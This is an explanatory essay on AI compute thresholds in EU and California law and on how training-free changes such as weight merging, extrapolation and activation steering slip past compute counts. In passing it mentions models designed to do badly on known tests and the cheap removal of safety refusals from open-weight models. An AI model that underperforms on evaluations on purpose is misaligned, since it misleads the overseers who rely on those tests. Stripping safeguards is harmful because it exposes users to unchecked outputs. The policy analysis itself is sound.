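# AI model changes made without training, and the compute thresholds of AI law

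## What compute thresholds count, and how a model changes without training

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Developers of models above the threshold have duties that developers of smaller models do not, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act and California's law on "frontier" AI, the usual name for the most capable models, both set such thresholds. Lawmakers use training compute because, so far, the most capable models have tended to come from the largest training runs.

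A model can also be changed without training. Somebody who has the files of a finished model can average them with another model's, move them further in the direction training last moved them, or edit them by direct calculation. Or they can leave the files alone and alter the model's internal signals while it runs. These changes take very little computation, so they add almost nothing to a count of training operations. How much stronger or less safe they can make a model is an empirical question, and people disagree about what the law should do about them.

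### What happens in training

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a calculation called a forward pass, the computer multiplies and adds numbers layer by layer to predict the next token.

During training, a backward pass follows the forward pass. The software compares the prediction with the actual next token, then works back through the layers to find which direction to shift each weight to reduce the error. It shifts each weight slightly in that direction and moves on to the next batch of text. Training repeats this cycle over trillions of tokens. When people use a finished model, which engineers call inference, only forward passes run and the weights don't change.

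Developers do most of the training in one long run on broad data, called pre-training. Fine-tuning is the same cycle on a smaller, chosen data set, starting from the pre-trained weights. It can teach a model a speciality or make it refuse harmful requests.

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations in training, and it is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

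For an ordinary language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6PD

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token on the forward pass, and the backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations, which gives the factor of 6. The formula suits dense models, which use every weight for every token. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those P should be the number used per token.

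The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method, or any other that is accurate to within 30 percent.

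### Why lawmakers count it

The EU's lawmakers explained their choice in the Act's preamble, where they called cumulative training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 111*). Heim and Koessler explain that more compute reliably lowers a model's loss, meaning its average prediction error. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. All three relationships are imprecise, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

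The reasons for using compute are mostly practical. Developers have to reserve chips months ahead, so they can estimate a training run's compute before it begins, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. The figure costs little to calculate, and cloud companies can check it without seeing the model or its data. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, using rental prices they admit are optimistic and excluding staff costs. The Commission argues that compute combines the size of the model and the quantity of data in one number, so one threshold can replace two. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise attributes the appeal of compute to ease, because it lets regulators identify potentially dangerous systems in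 advance, though imperfectly.

Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game, since a developer who trains with less of it gets a weaker model. Of their reasons, this is the one that training-free changes call into question. It seems right for a developer who builds a model from scratch with a given design and training method. It is much less obvious for one who starts from weights that another company has already trained, because that developer can use very little compute and still have a strong model.

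### The main thresholds

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market.

| Training compute | Where | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU, Commission guidelines | Marks a model as general-purpose if it generates text or speech, or makes images or video from text. The provider owes technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. |
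| 10^25 FLOP | EU, AI Act, Article 51 | Raises a presumption of "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft and attack. |
| 10^26 operations | California, SB 53 | Makes the developer a "frontier developer". One with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing the risks. |

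Neither European threshold is decisive on its own. A model above 10^23 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below that figure may be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP can argue that it is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below that figure as one of the most advanced. The 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the 10^25 threshold. The threshold and the Commission's power to change it both appear in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026.

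California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. According to the National Law Review, the law defines a frontier developer as any person who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. Large developers have a heavier duty, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). They must write a "frontier AI framework", comply with it, publish it and review it every year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 had used the same 10^26 threshold to decide which companies had to report to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

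Both laws count compute used after the initial large training run. Under the same recital, the European total includes compute for methods meant to raise a model's capabilities before deployment, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission asks providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a provider made the model by merging existing weights, the compute that trained those weights also counts. The total excludes compute used only for testing and compute used to train a "teacher" model whose outputs a new model learns to imitate. For models below the systemic-risk class, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the weights. California's total also includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial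 Intelligence Act* (2025).

Heim and Koessler favored counting only the compute used in pre-training. They reasoned that developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times, so measuring each version again would be a great burden for little gain. In the cases they knew of in 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and never more than about 14 percent except for one small robotics model.

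### Five ways to change a finished model

A training-free modification changes a finished model's behaviour without training that model further. Most of the discussion concerns five techniques.

Model merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. Weight extrapolation takes the change that earlier training made to a model's weights and moves them further in the same direction. A direct weight edit changes chosen weights by a calculated amount, for instance to replace one stored fact with another. Layer duplication copies a block of the model's layers and inserts the copy into the model, so that the signal passes through the same weights twice. In activation steering, the operator leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer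 to layer as the model runs.

All five require access to the model's internals. The original developer has that access, and so does everyone else if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its weights.

This definition is too wide. Writing a better prompt also changes a model's behaviour without training, and so does retrieval, in which software looks up documents and places them in the prompt. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, August 2026) helps to narrow it. The paper sorts 48 techniques by, among other things, their mechanism, meaning what part of the system changes and how.

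| Mechanism | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric update | Weights, through gradient-based training | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| Parameter composition | Weights, through algebra | Merging, task arithmetic, closed-form knowledge editing |
| Activation-space manipulation | Activations, while the model runs | Steering |
| Context injection | Only the input | Prompting, retrieval |

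Task arithmetic, in the second row, means adding or subtracting task vectors. A task vector is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from.

"Training-free" here mainly means the two middle rows, where somebody alters the model itself, not just its input as in the last row, and does so without the backward passes of the first. Weight extrapolation is not listed separately among the 48 techniques, but it belongs with merging because it is algebra on weights. Layer duplication is harder to place. It probably fits best in a further category, architectural modification, which covers changes to the path of the calculation that leave existing weights untouched. However, the examples in that category are newly added sub-networks and routing, while layer duplication only repeats a layer the model already has.

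The taxonomy also shows differences among these methods, all of which use little compute. Merging needs only the models' weights and no data. Afdideh and colleagues call a merged model "lineage-opaque" because nobody can trace its behaviour to one parent model. The effect of steering normally ends with the run, but a company that stores a steering vector and loads it every time has made a lasting change to its product. Afdideh and colleagues add that a method's category does not alone decide the legal consequence, which also depends on what the system is for and how much harm it could do.

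### How free "training-free" is

The label "training-free" applies to the last step and the person who takes it, but it would be misleading as a description of the weights' whole history. Merging two models relies on the training each has already had, which somebody paid for. Extrapolation likewise extends an earlier training run.

Finding a good merge can also take compute, because a developer may try many mixing ratios and test each candidate. Each test consists of forward passes, which take about two operations per weight per token. Testing 1,000 merges of a model with 70 billion parameters on a million tokens each would take 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or a little over five days on one A100 at full speed. That is not negligible, but it is tiny compared with training. It is unclear whether this compute belongs in the legal count, since the Commission leaves out compute spent on purely diagnostic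 tests, but these tests also help to choose the final weights.

Steering vectors also have to be computed. A common method is to run the model on two contrasting sets of examples, such as requests it refuses and requests it answers, record the activations, and subtract one set's average from the other's. This again uses only forward passes. Some editing methods are closer to training because they take gradient steps to work out the change. Afdideh and colleagues accordingly list knowledge editing under both parametric update and parameter composition. Because the boundary is unclear here, lawmakers who based a definition on the word "training" would have to specify whether it covers such edits.

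### What a merge costs

For a dense model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13, or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A single A100 running at its full rated speed would need more than 600 years to do this much computation. The model is well above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models and somewhat below its threshold for systemic risk.

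Averaging two such models with the same layout, with 60 percent of one and 40 percent of the other, takes two multiplications and one addition for each weight of the new model. For 70 billion weights, that is 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP, about as much computation as the model uses to generate one and a half tokens of text. The processor could do the arithmetic in under a millisecond if the numbers reached it fast enough, but copying the files takes far longer.

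Under the Commission's indicative test, someone other than the original provider who changes a model becomes its provider if the change used more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the merge falls short of that by a factor of 10^13.

Ordinary fine-tuning also falls short of the test. A run over a billion tokens would use 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, a five-thousandth of the compute required. Lawmakers could lower the fraction enough to cover heavier kinds of fine-tuning, but they could not sensibly lower it enough to cover weight averaging, because the limit would then also cover a model's reply to a short greeting. Afdideh and colleagues, drawing on work by Hacker and Holweg, raise the same concern about knowledge editing and steering, which can change behaviour substantially with negligible compute.

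If the parents' training counts, a merged model can exceed the systemic-risk threshold even though neither parent did. For example, merging two models that companies trained separately would count as 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, although the few lines of code that merge them perform only 2.1 × 10^11 operations. People more often merge fine-tuned versions of one base model, and the total is then much lower if the shared pre-training counts only once.

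There are four competing views on what to do about this. The first is that compute thresholds only need to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and that they still do so despite modifications that use little compute. The second is that the count should be changed to include compute it now misses. The third is that regulators should judge a modification by how it affects a model's capabilities and safety, however much compute it used. The fourth is that regulation should focus less on individual models and attach duties to the companies that build them, to their release and to how people use them.

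## The view that compute thresholds are good enough as a first filter

Heim and Koessler regard training compute as only a crude proxy for risk, and think a threshold should serve only as an "initial filter" for finding models "that warrant regulatory oversight and further scrutiny". Closer tests should then determine what the developer has to do. Such a filter can make mistakes, as long as somebody can correct them later and it rarely misses a dangerous model. People who hold this view can accept that a model can be changed with almost no compute, but they have to show that such changes seldom produce a dangerous model that the law would otherwise have caught.

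### What the filter is for

Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger duties that are cheap and easy to undo, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. Expensive or lasting restrictions should wait for better evidence, including the results of those tests. They point out that other laws already work this way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it creates for society, even if no one has shown that it does harm.

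The AI Act goes somewhat further, because the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP must also reduce risks and secure the model. Heim and Koessler would let test results determine how much of this each provider has to do. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a critical article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, accepts President Biden's threshold as "a plausible first draft" for getting a few large companies to talk to the government, but predicts that thresholds will fail for anything that imposes real costs on developers.

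The obvious alternative is to test directly what models can do. Heim and Koessler agree that such tests track risk more closely than compute does, but the tests are expensive, researchers disagree about how to run them, and they can't start until the model exists. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the results, and a company can design a model to do badly on a known test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after California's governor questioned compute thresholds in 2024, argues that without a filter, developers would have to run thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no risk, and that many startups could not afford them.

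The European Commission gives similar reasons for its lower threshold, which marks a model as general-purpose. It calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable measure for now, partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily. Many companies have to find out whether the law applies to them, so the Commission wants a simple test. Providers who estimate before training that they will stay below the systemic-risk threshold must keep monitoring their compute use for as long as the model is in use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats this compromise between what lawmakers care about and what they can measure as unavoidable for any threshold.

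The EU can correct the filter's mistakes in both directions. A provider can contest its model's classification, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate models that the threshold missed. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) rely on this power when they say the threshold need not be perfect. They suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. That might catch a merge that made a small model much stronger, but probably not a model that had lost its safety training, because that model's scores on ordinary tests could stay the same.

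### Why covering the parent model may be enough

Heim and Koessler wrote mainly about fine-tuning, and the Commission about modifications in general. Together they supply most of an argument that also applies to merging, extrapolation, steering and direct edits:

1. A modified model draws its abilities from its parents.
2. If a parent has dangerous abilities, it is above the threshold and the law already covers it.
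3. The parent's developer must assess the risks of foreseeable modifications.
4. The law therefore loses little by ignoring the person who makes the modification.

The claim about abilities holds only if training-free changes can't make a model much more capable than its best parent. Heim and Koessler expect improvements after pre-training to be incremental and doubt that they will let a model "leapfrog" others with orders of magnitude more compute, but they cite estimates that such improvements can have the same effect as 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Regulators should therefore consider models in their improved form when they set a threshold, and could leave a margin of about tenfold for better techniques. A new technique equivalent to a twentyfold increase in training compute would exceed that margin.

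Erben and colleagues say that when two models are merged, adding their compute together does not bring a proportional gain in ability. This claim is too weak to support the argument, because a merged model could fall far short of doubling its parents' abilities and still be better than both. They also report that compute predicts average performance over many tasks much better than performance on any one task. In one case, fine-tuning with about 2 percent of the original compute raised a small model's score on a standard mathematics test from 45 to 68 percent. That gain came from training, so it is little evidence about merging, but a dangerous ability could be just as narrow. The most relevant experiments compare merged or extrapolated models with their best parent, on average performance and on single skills.

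The claim that the law already covers dangerous parent models is true only if the threshold is low enough to include them and the law can reach their developers. The claim looks doubtful for California's threshold of 10^26 operations, now that Anthropic has disclosed that it trained some frontier models with less. It is more plausible for a threshold of 10^25. The best test is to look at the compute used to train capable open-weight models, which are the ones outsiders can modify, and at the reach of each country's law over foreign developers.

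Foreseeability is harder to judge. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and providers must assess such risks throughout a model's life. The Commission says that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how the risk will change when someone else modifies the model using more than a third of its original training compute. This suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

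But compute seems a poor guide to what a developer can foresee. Anyone who releases an open-weight model can expect people to remove its refusals, which takes very little compute, and can test for this by removing them before release. Heim and Koessler similarly advise evaluators to fine-tune and otherwise enhance a model to find its full capabilities. They add that minor variants of a model need no new tests if its developer tested the original. A developer can't test a merge with someone else's model before that model exists. Experiments on how merging, steering and direct edits affect safety training can show whether their effects are regular enough for a developer to predict.

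Even if the developer foresees a modification, little is lost by ignoring the modifier only if the developer can do whatever the modifier could usefully have done. This is mostly true for a closed model. Only the developer has the weights, and the Commission treats the developer's later changes as part of the same model, so the original duties continue. The developer of an open-weight model can strengthen it before release or decide not to release it, but can't recall the copies afterwards. The modifier knows what changed, and could test the new version, warn its users or stop distributing it. A defender of compute thresholds can reply that a duty on modifiers does little if the authorities can't find them, and that the most dangerous modifiers are the least likely to give their names. The strength of this reply depends on how well investigators can trace a changed model to the models it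 was made from and to the person who changed it.

The argument is therefore strongest when someone uses a method the developer knew about to remove the refusals from a model well above the threshold, and weakest when someone combines models that were all below the threshold and the result has a dangerous skill that none of them had.

### Hooker's objection

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker rejects the filter itself. She concludes that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, fine-tuning and new designs let small models do what only large ones could do before. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 percent to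 about 77 percent in two years. Hooker also cites Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters that easily outperforms the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can say where a threshold should go. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, predict a model's loss. They are much worse at predicting when a particular ability will appear, which is what a regulator needs to know. None of the policies Hooker examined includes a reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number.

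Two of Hooker's points bear on training-free changes. One is that a model with safety training and a model without it count as equally risky if they used the same compute. The Commission's rules suggest an answer. The systemic-risk class depends on what a model can do, so a provider can't escape it by pointing to safeguards, and a model with good safeguards and a copy without them both belong in it. That is a sensible way to choose which models to examine, but it helps only if somebody examines the copy, and under the parent-model argument nobody is required to do so.

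Hooker also notes that policies did not say how to count compute for averaged models. If only the final model's compute counts, the total may understate the risk, because averaging can improve performance. The Commission has since told providers to include the compute used to train the models they merge. Erben and colleagues worry instead that summing the models' compute makes a merged model look stronger than it is and discourages a useful technique.

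Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises some relevant problems but "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. They agree that more efficient methods will weaken any fixed threshold, but expect this to happen gradually, which would give regulators time to change the number. Transformer adds that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but the most advanced language models have consistently been those with the most training compute.

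These positions are closer than they sound. Most of Hooker's comparisons are between newer small models and older large ones. They measure size in parameters, but a small model trained on much more text may have used a fair share of the larger one's compute. The comparisons show that compute is a poor way to rank models from different years. It may still be a fairly good way to rank models from the same year, and a filter for the current frontier needs only that. But a statute with a fixed threshold applies the same number to models from different years.

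Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a moving one. Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked on an index that combines compute with tests of performance and specific risks. Heim and Koessler are also open to moving thresholds and additional measures, but they want the first step to use something that developers can calculate early and can't easily manipulate. An index that includes test scores would catch a model that merging had made much stronger, but someone would have to test a large number of models, many of them harmless.

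### How the view has changed since 2025

The defenders have become more cautious. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, still call compute "our best available proxy", but accept that its correlation with capability has weakened as developers do more of the work after pre-training. They cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that used about 20 percent of its compute after pre-training, and write that they would probably not have expected this a year earlier. That counts against the hope that the relation between compute and capability will change slowly enough for regulators to keep up.

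Critics have added new versions of Hooker's objection. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold could match one above it if its operator spends more compute on each answer, though these gains can level off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can reach similar capabilities with much less compute by reusing existing models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. It instead defines frontier AI by performance, as any system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. A strong merged model would meet that definition even if the merge took very little compute.

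*Beyond Training* (2026) calls thresholds a "useful pre-screen" at the training stage, but says they do not govern what happens to a model afterwards. The parent-model argument requires thresholds to do more, because it relies on the original developer's duties to deal with what other people do later.

The claim that thresholds spare small developers is also disputed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that the burden will stay low because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so once or twice a year. But it assumes that the threshold will rise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that, by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed one of 10^26. In November 2026, the former White House adviser David Sacks objected that a proposed American threshold of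 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers and favour richer ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 and using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the forecast is right, that threshold will cover at least four times as many models as intended by the end of 2028, and regulators will have to raise it again.

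Each increase in the threshold would weaken the argument that the parent model is already covered. If a company used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train an open-weight model, EU law now presumes that the model poses systemic risk. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would remove that presumption, though anyone could still download the model and merge it with others. Erben and colleagues think that models of earlier generations probably don't pose systemic risks, in which case little would be lost. But their judgement is about unmodified models, and it extends to modified versions only if training-free changes add little capability.

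## The view that the compute count should be repaired

A law can keep its compute threshold and still cover more models by changing how it counts compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (February 2025), by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, describes four techniques that let a model's abilities grow faster than its counted compute, and proposes a repair for each. The American half of the plan concerns President Biden's revoked executive order, but it would fit California's law just as well because the threshold is the same.

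Most of the repairs are based on "adjusted compute", the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance by training from scratch. On this view, if a shortcut halves the compute needed to reach a given performance, the law should halve the threshold for models that use it.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None, but it splits the training into separate runs | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
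| Reusing a trained model as a teacher | Up to about tenfold | Apply the duties whenever the teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Growing a large model from a small one | 20–76% | Lower the threshold to between a half and a fifth of its normal level |
| Spending more compute on each answer | About a hundredfold, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | Convert the extra compute into training compute and add it to the total |

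### How the four repairs work

If a law counts each training run separately, a company can take a model just under the threshold, fine-tune it in a second run that is also under the threshold, and get roughly what one larger run would have produced. European law already adds the runs together. Pistillo and Villalobos would add them only when the fine-tuning is substantial, because small runs are too common for regulators to track. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

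Their figure of 15 percent comes from a scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Loss varies by about 1 percent by chance, so they require a fall of 2 percent before they call an improvement real:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer therefore needs 14.4 percent more compute for a detectable gain, which they round up.

However, this is a gain in loss, and regulators care about abilities. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, compares loss and abilities for several models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Later reinforcement learning had raised the scores but barely changed the loss. So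 a run too small to produce a detectable fall in loss might still change what a model can do. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a fine-tuning method that greatly improved a model's results on practical tasks with between 0.1 and 1 percent of the pre-training compute.

As a second repair, Pistillo and Villalobos would regulate a student model whenever its teacher is above the threshold. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. In kickstarting, a reinforcement learning method, the student also learns from a teacher but may surpass it. One kickstarted agent matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. Otherwise, a company could avoid the threshold by training a huge teacher, never releasing it, and selling only the student. Later that year, the Commission took the opposite approach and told providers to leave the teacher's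 training compute out of the total.

Their alternative, a threshold ten times lower for such student models, looks too blunt. In one comparison that they reproduce, the best distilled models saved 60 percent of the compute, which is a factor of two and a half. A tenfold cut would therefore overstate those models' effective compute by a factor of four.

Model growth is closest to the techniques that need no training. The developer first trains a small model, then uses its weights to fill part of a larger one and trains the larger one. Because part of the network already works, the larger model learns faster than one that starts from random numbers. In one study, the grown models reached the same performance with about half the usual compute, and training the small model took 1 percent of the total. Other studies report savings of 20 to 76 percent. The highest figure comes from an image model;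 the same method saved 39 and 60 percent on two language models, both tiny by current standards. These percentages may not carry over to a frontier model.

Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold for grown models to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 if regulators want to be cautious, and the European one to 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^24. This works because growth still ends in a large training run, which the law can measure. Layer duplication copies layers into a model and can be done without further training, which leaves no run to measure against the lower threshold.

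The last repair, proposed by Pistillo and Villalobos, would count extra compute used to produce answers as extra training compute. If an operator used a thousand times the usual compute on each answer, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would count as if it had been trained with 10^26, a hundred times more. They admit that the expense may deter developers from using this much compute on answers, and that policing the practice would be hard in mathematics and coding, where even quite small models can gain a lot from extra compute.

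### The dispute over the number

These repairs all lower the threshold for somebody, but much of the political pressure in 2026 was to raise it. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. That summer's amendments left the threshold at 10^25.

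In Washington the argument began with a draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October and used the same figure of 10^25. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, confirming that the draft put the company's published policy proposals into legislative language. David Sacks answered the draft in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", reproduced in part in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". By the time he returned to the subject on November 30, the case against 10^25 included a comparison, reported by EconoTimes, with the roughly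 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, a hundred times more.

Four days later Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outside estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first long run. The figure is therefore roughly comparable with California's count, which also includes later training.

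For those models, the gap between the proposed cutoff and the frontier is less than tenfold. But the statement covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. Sacks's figure could be right for them. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it proposed 10^25, but it knows its own training compute, which its critics have to guess.

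The disclosure is a problem for anyone who, like Erben and colleagues, wants to raise the European threshold to 10^26. A threshold meant to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models would miss some of the leading models of 2026. California's law is less exposed, because a single model above 10^26 is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But the law would not cover a company that kept every model below that figure, however good the models were.

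None of this answers Sacks's other objection, which is about which companies bear the burden. On Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs a few million dollars, which many startups can raise. There may well be no single threshold that now covers the efficient frontier models and spares the smaller companies. If so, lawmakers have to choose between missing some of those models and burdening some smaller companies, or add a second test that isn't based on compute.

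### Lowering the threshold does not reach a merge

Lawmakers could adopt Anthropic's position, or go further and adopt the tenfold reduction for reused models, which would lower the European threshold to 10^24. Averaging two 70-billion-parameter models would still fall below that threshold by a factor of about five trillion. The 15 percent rule would not cover it either, because it sets the threshold at about the same level for models of that size.

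A discount also works only for methods that involve a large training run. Growing a model saves some fraction of such a run, so a regulator can estimate the fraction and adjust for it. Merging, steering and direct edits involve no large run of their own, so dividing the threshold by two or by ten makes no practical difference to them.

Lower thresholds bring more parent models under the law. A developer whose model now falls just short of the European threshold would have to examine it before release and think about what other people might do with it. That strengthens the argument that covering the parent is enough, but it puts no duty on whoever changes the model.

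### Counting the parents' compute reaches too much

The other repair counts the parent models' compute as the modified model's, as the Commission's guidelines do for merges. Merging is not one of the four techniques in the plan, but Harned had already warned about it in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note for the law firm Fenwick written while California was debating an earlier bill, SB 1047. He warned that merging could make a model's training compute harder to determine and could produce a model better than its parts.

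Counting this way closes the gap but covers too much. Suppose a company used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train an open-weight model. A hobbyist downloads two fine-tuned versions of it, one good at French and the other at writing fiction, and averages their weights on a rented machine. The count would class the resulting French storytelling model with the most dangerous systems in the world. It would be at about three times the European threshold for systemic risk if the shared pre-training counts once, and about six times if it counts twice.

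The merged model would get the same total if the hobbyist had merged in a version without refusals. Attributed compute records a model's ancestry, and a harmless model can have the same ancestry as a harmful one. Likewise, a direct edit that corrects one outdated fact can get the same total as an edit that removes the model's safety training.

Summing compute gives arbitrary results near the threshold. If a base model used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and each fine-tuned version used a further 1 percent of that compute, a merge of five versions totals 9.98 × 10^24 and stays below the European threshold, while a merge of six totals 1.007 × 10^25 and crosses it. Both merged models are the same size as the base, and there is no reason to expect the sixth parent to cause a jump in risk.

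Harned describes a harder case, in which researchers combined six openly available models without changing their weights. The models processed one another's answers and produced better ones, and as a group they outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o on one benchmark. If merged weights inherit their parents' compute, it seems odd for this group to inherit none. But if the group does inherit compute, software that sends questions to several models could also count as a frontier model.

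Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their rules are easy to enforce because, at the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. They add that fine-tuning above their limit would cost more than $15 million for a model at the American threshold, so the rules would spare individuals and research centres. Both points hold for training but not for merging, because anyone who can load the files can merge them. They concede that distillation is similar, since it is cheap, a team of six built one well-known student model, and many more developers could take it up.

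### Exemptions and lighter duties

People who want to repair the compute count can answer the hobbyist's case by exempting small developers. Exempting small models would not help, because a merged model is normally as large as its parents. A revenue limit like the one California applies to its heavier duties would spare the hobbyist and most of the startups Sacks is worried about.

A revenue threshold would also exempt a small group that strips the safeguards from a very capable model and gives the result away. Revenue is a fair basis for excusing those who can't afford expensive testing, but it is a poor measure of danger. A sensible version would excuse small modifiers from the costly duties and keep a few cheap ones, such as naming the parent models and stating what was done to them. Lawmakers would also have to count affiliated companies together, or a large firm could avoid the rules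 by having a subsidiary with no sales do its merging.

Another option is a separate legal category for derivatives, as in SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos explain that this category included copies of a covered model with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning". With such a category, lawmakers can recognise a modified model without treating its maker as a frontier developer. However, the bill's category covered only descendants of models above 10^26 operations, so it would have excluded a strong merge of smaller models.

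An earlier draft of the same bill came closer to covering that case because it extended to any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This threshold is based on adjusted compute and would cover a powerful merge regardless of how much compute its parent models had used. But nobody can calculate a merge's adjusted compute from the arithmetic that produced it. Someone has to test the merged model and then estimate how much training compute would normally produce that score. By then, the regulator already knows from the test how capable the model is.

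## The view that a modification should be judged by its effects

A regulator that has to test a merged model before estimating its adjusted compute could skip the estimate and base duties on the test results. On this view, a modification should be judged by how it changed the model's abilities and behaviour, and the compute it used is at most evidence of that change. This approach suits merging, steering and direct edits, but someone has to decide which effects count, how large they must be and who should look for them.

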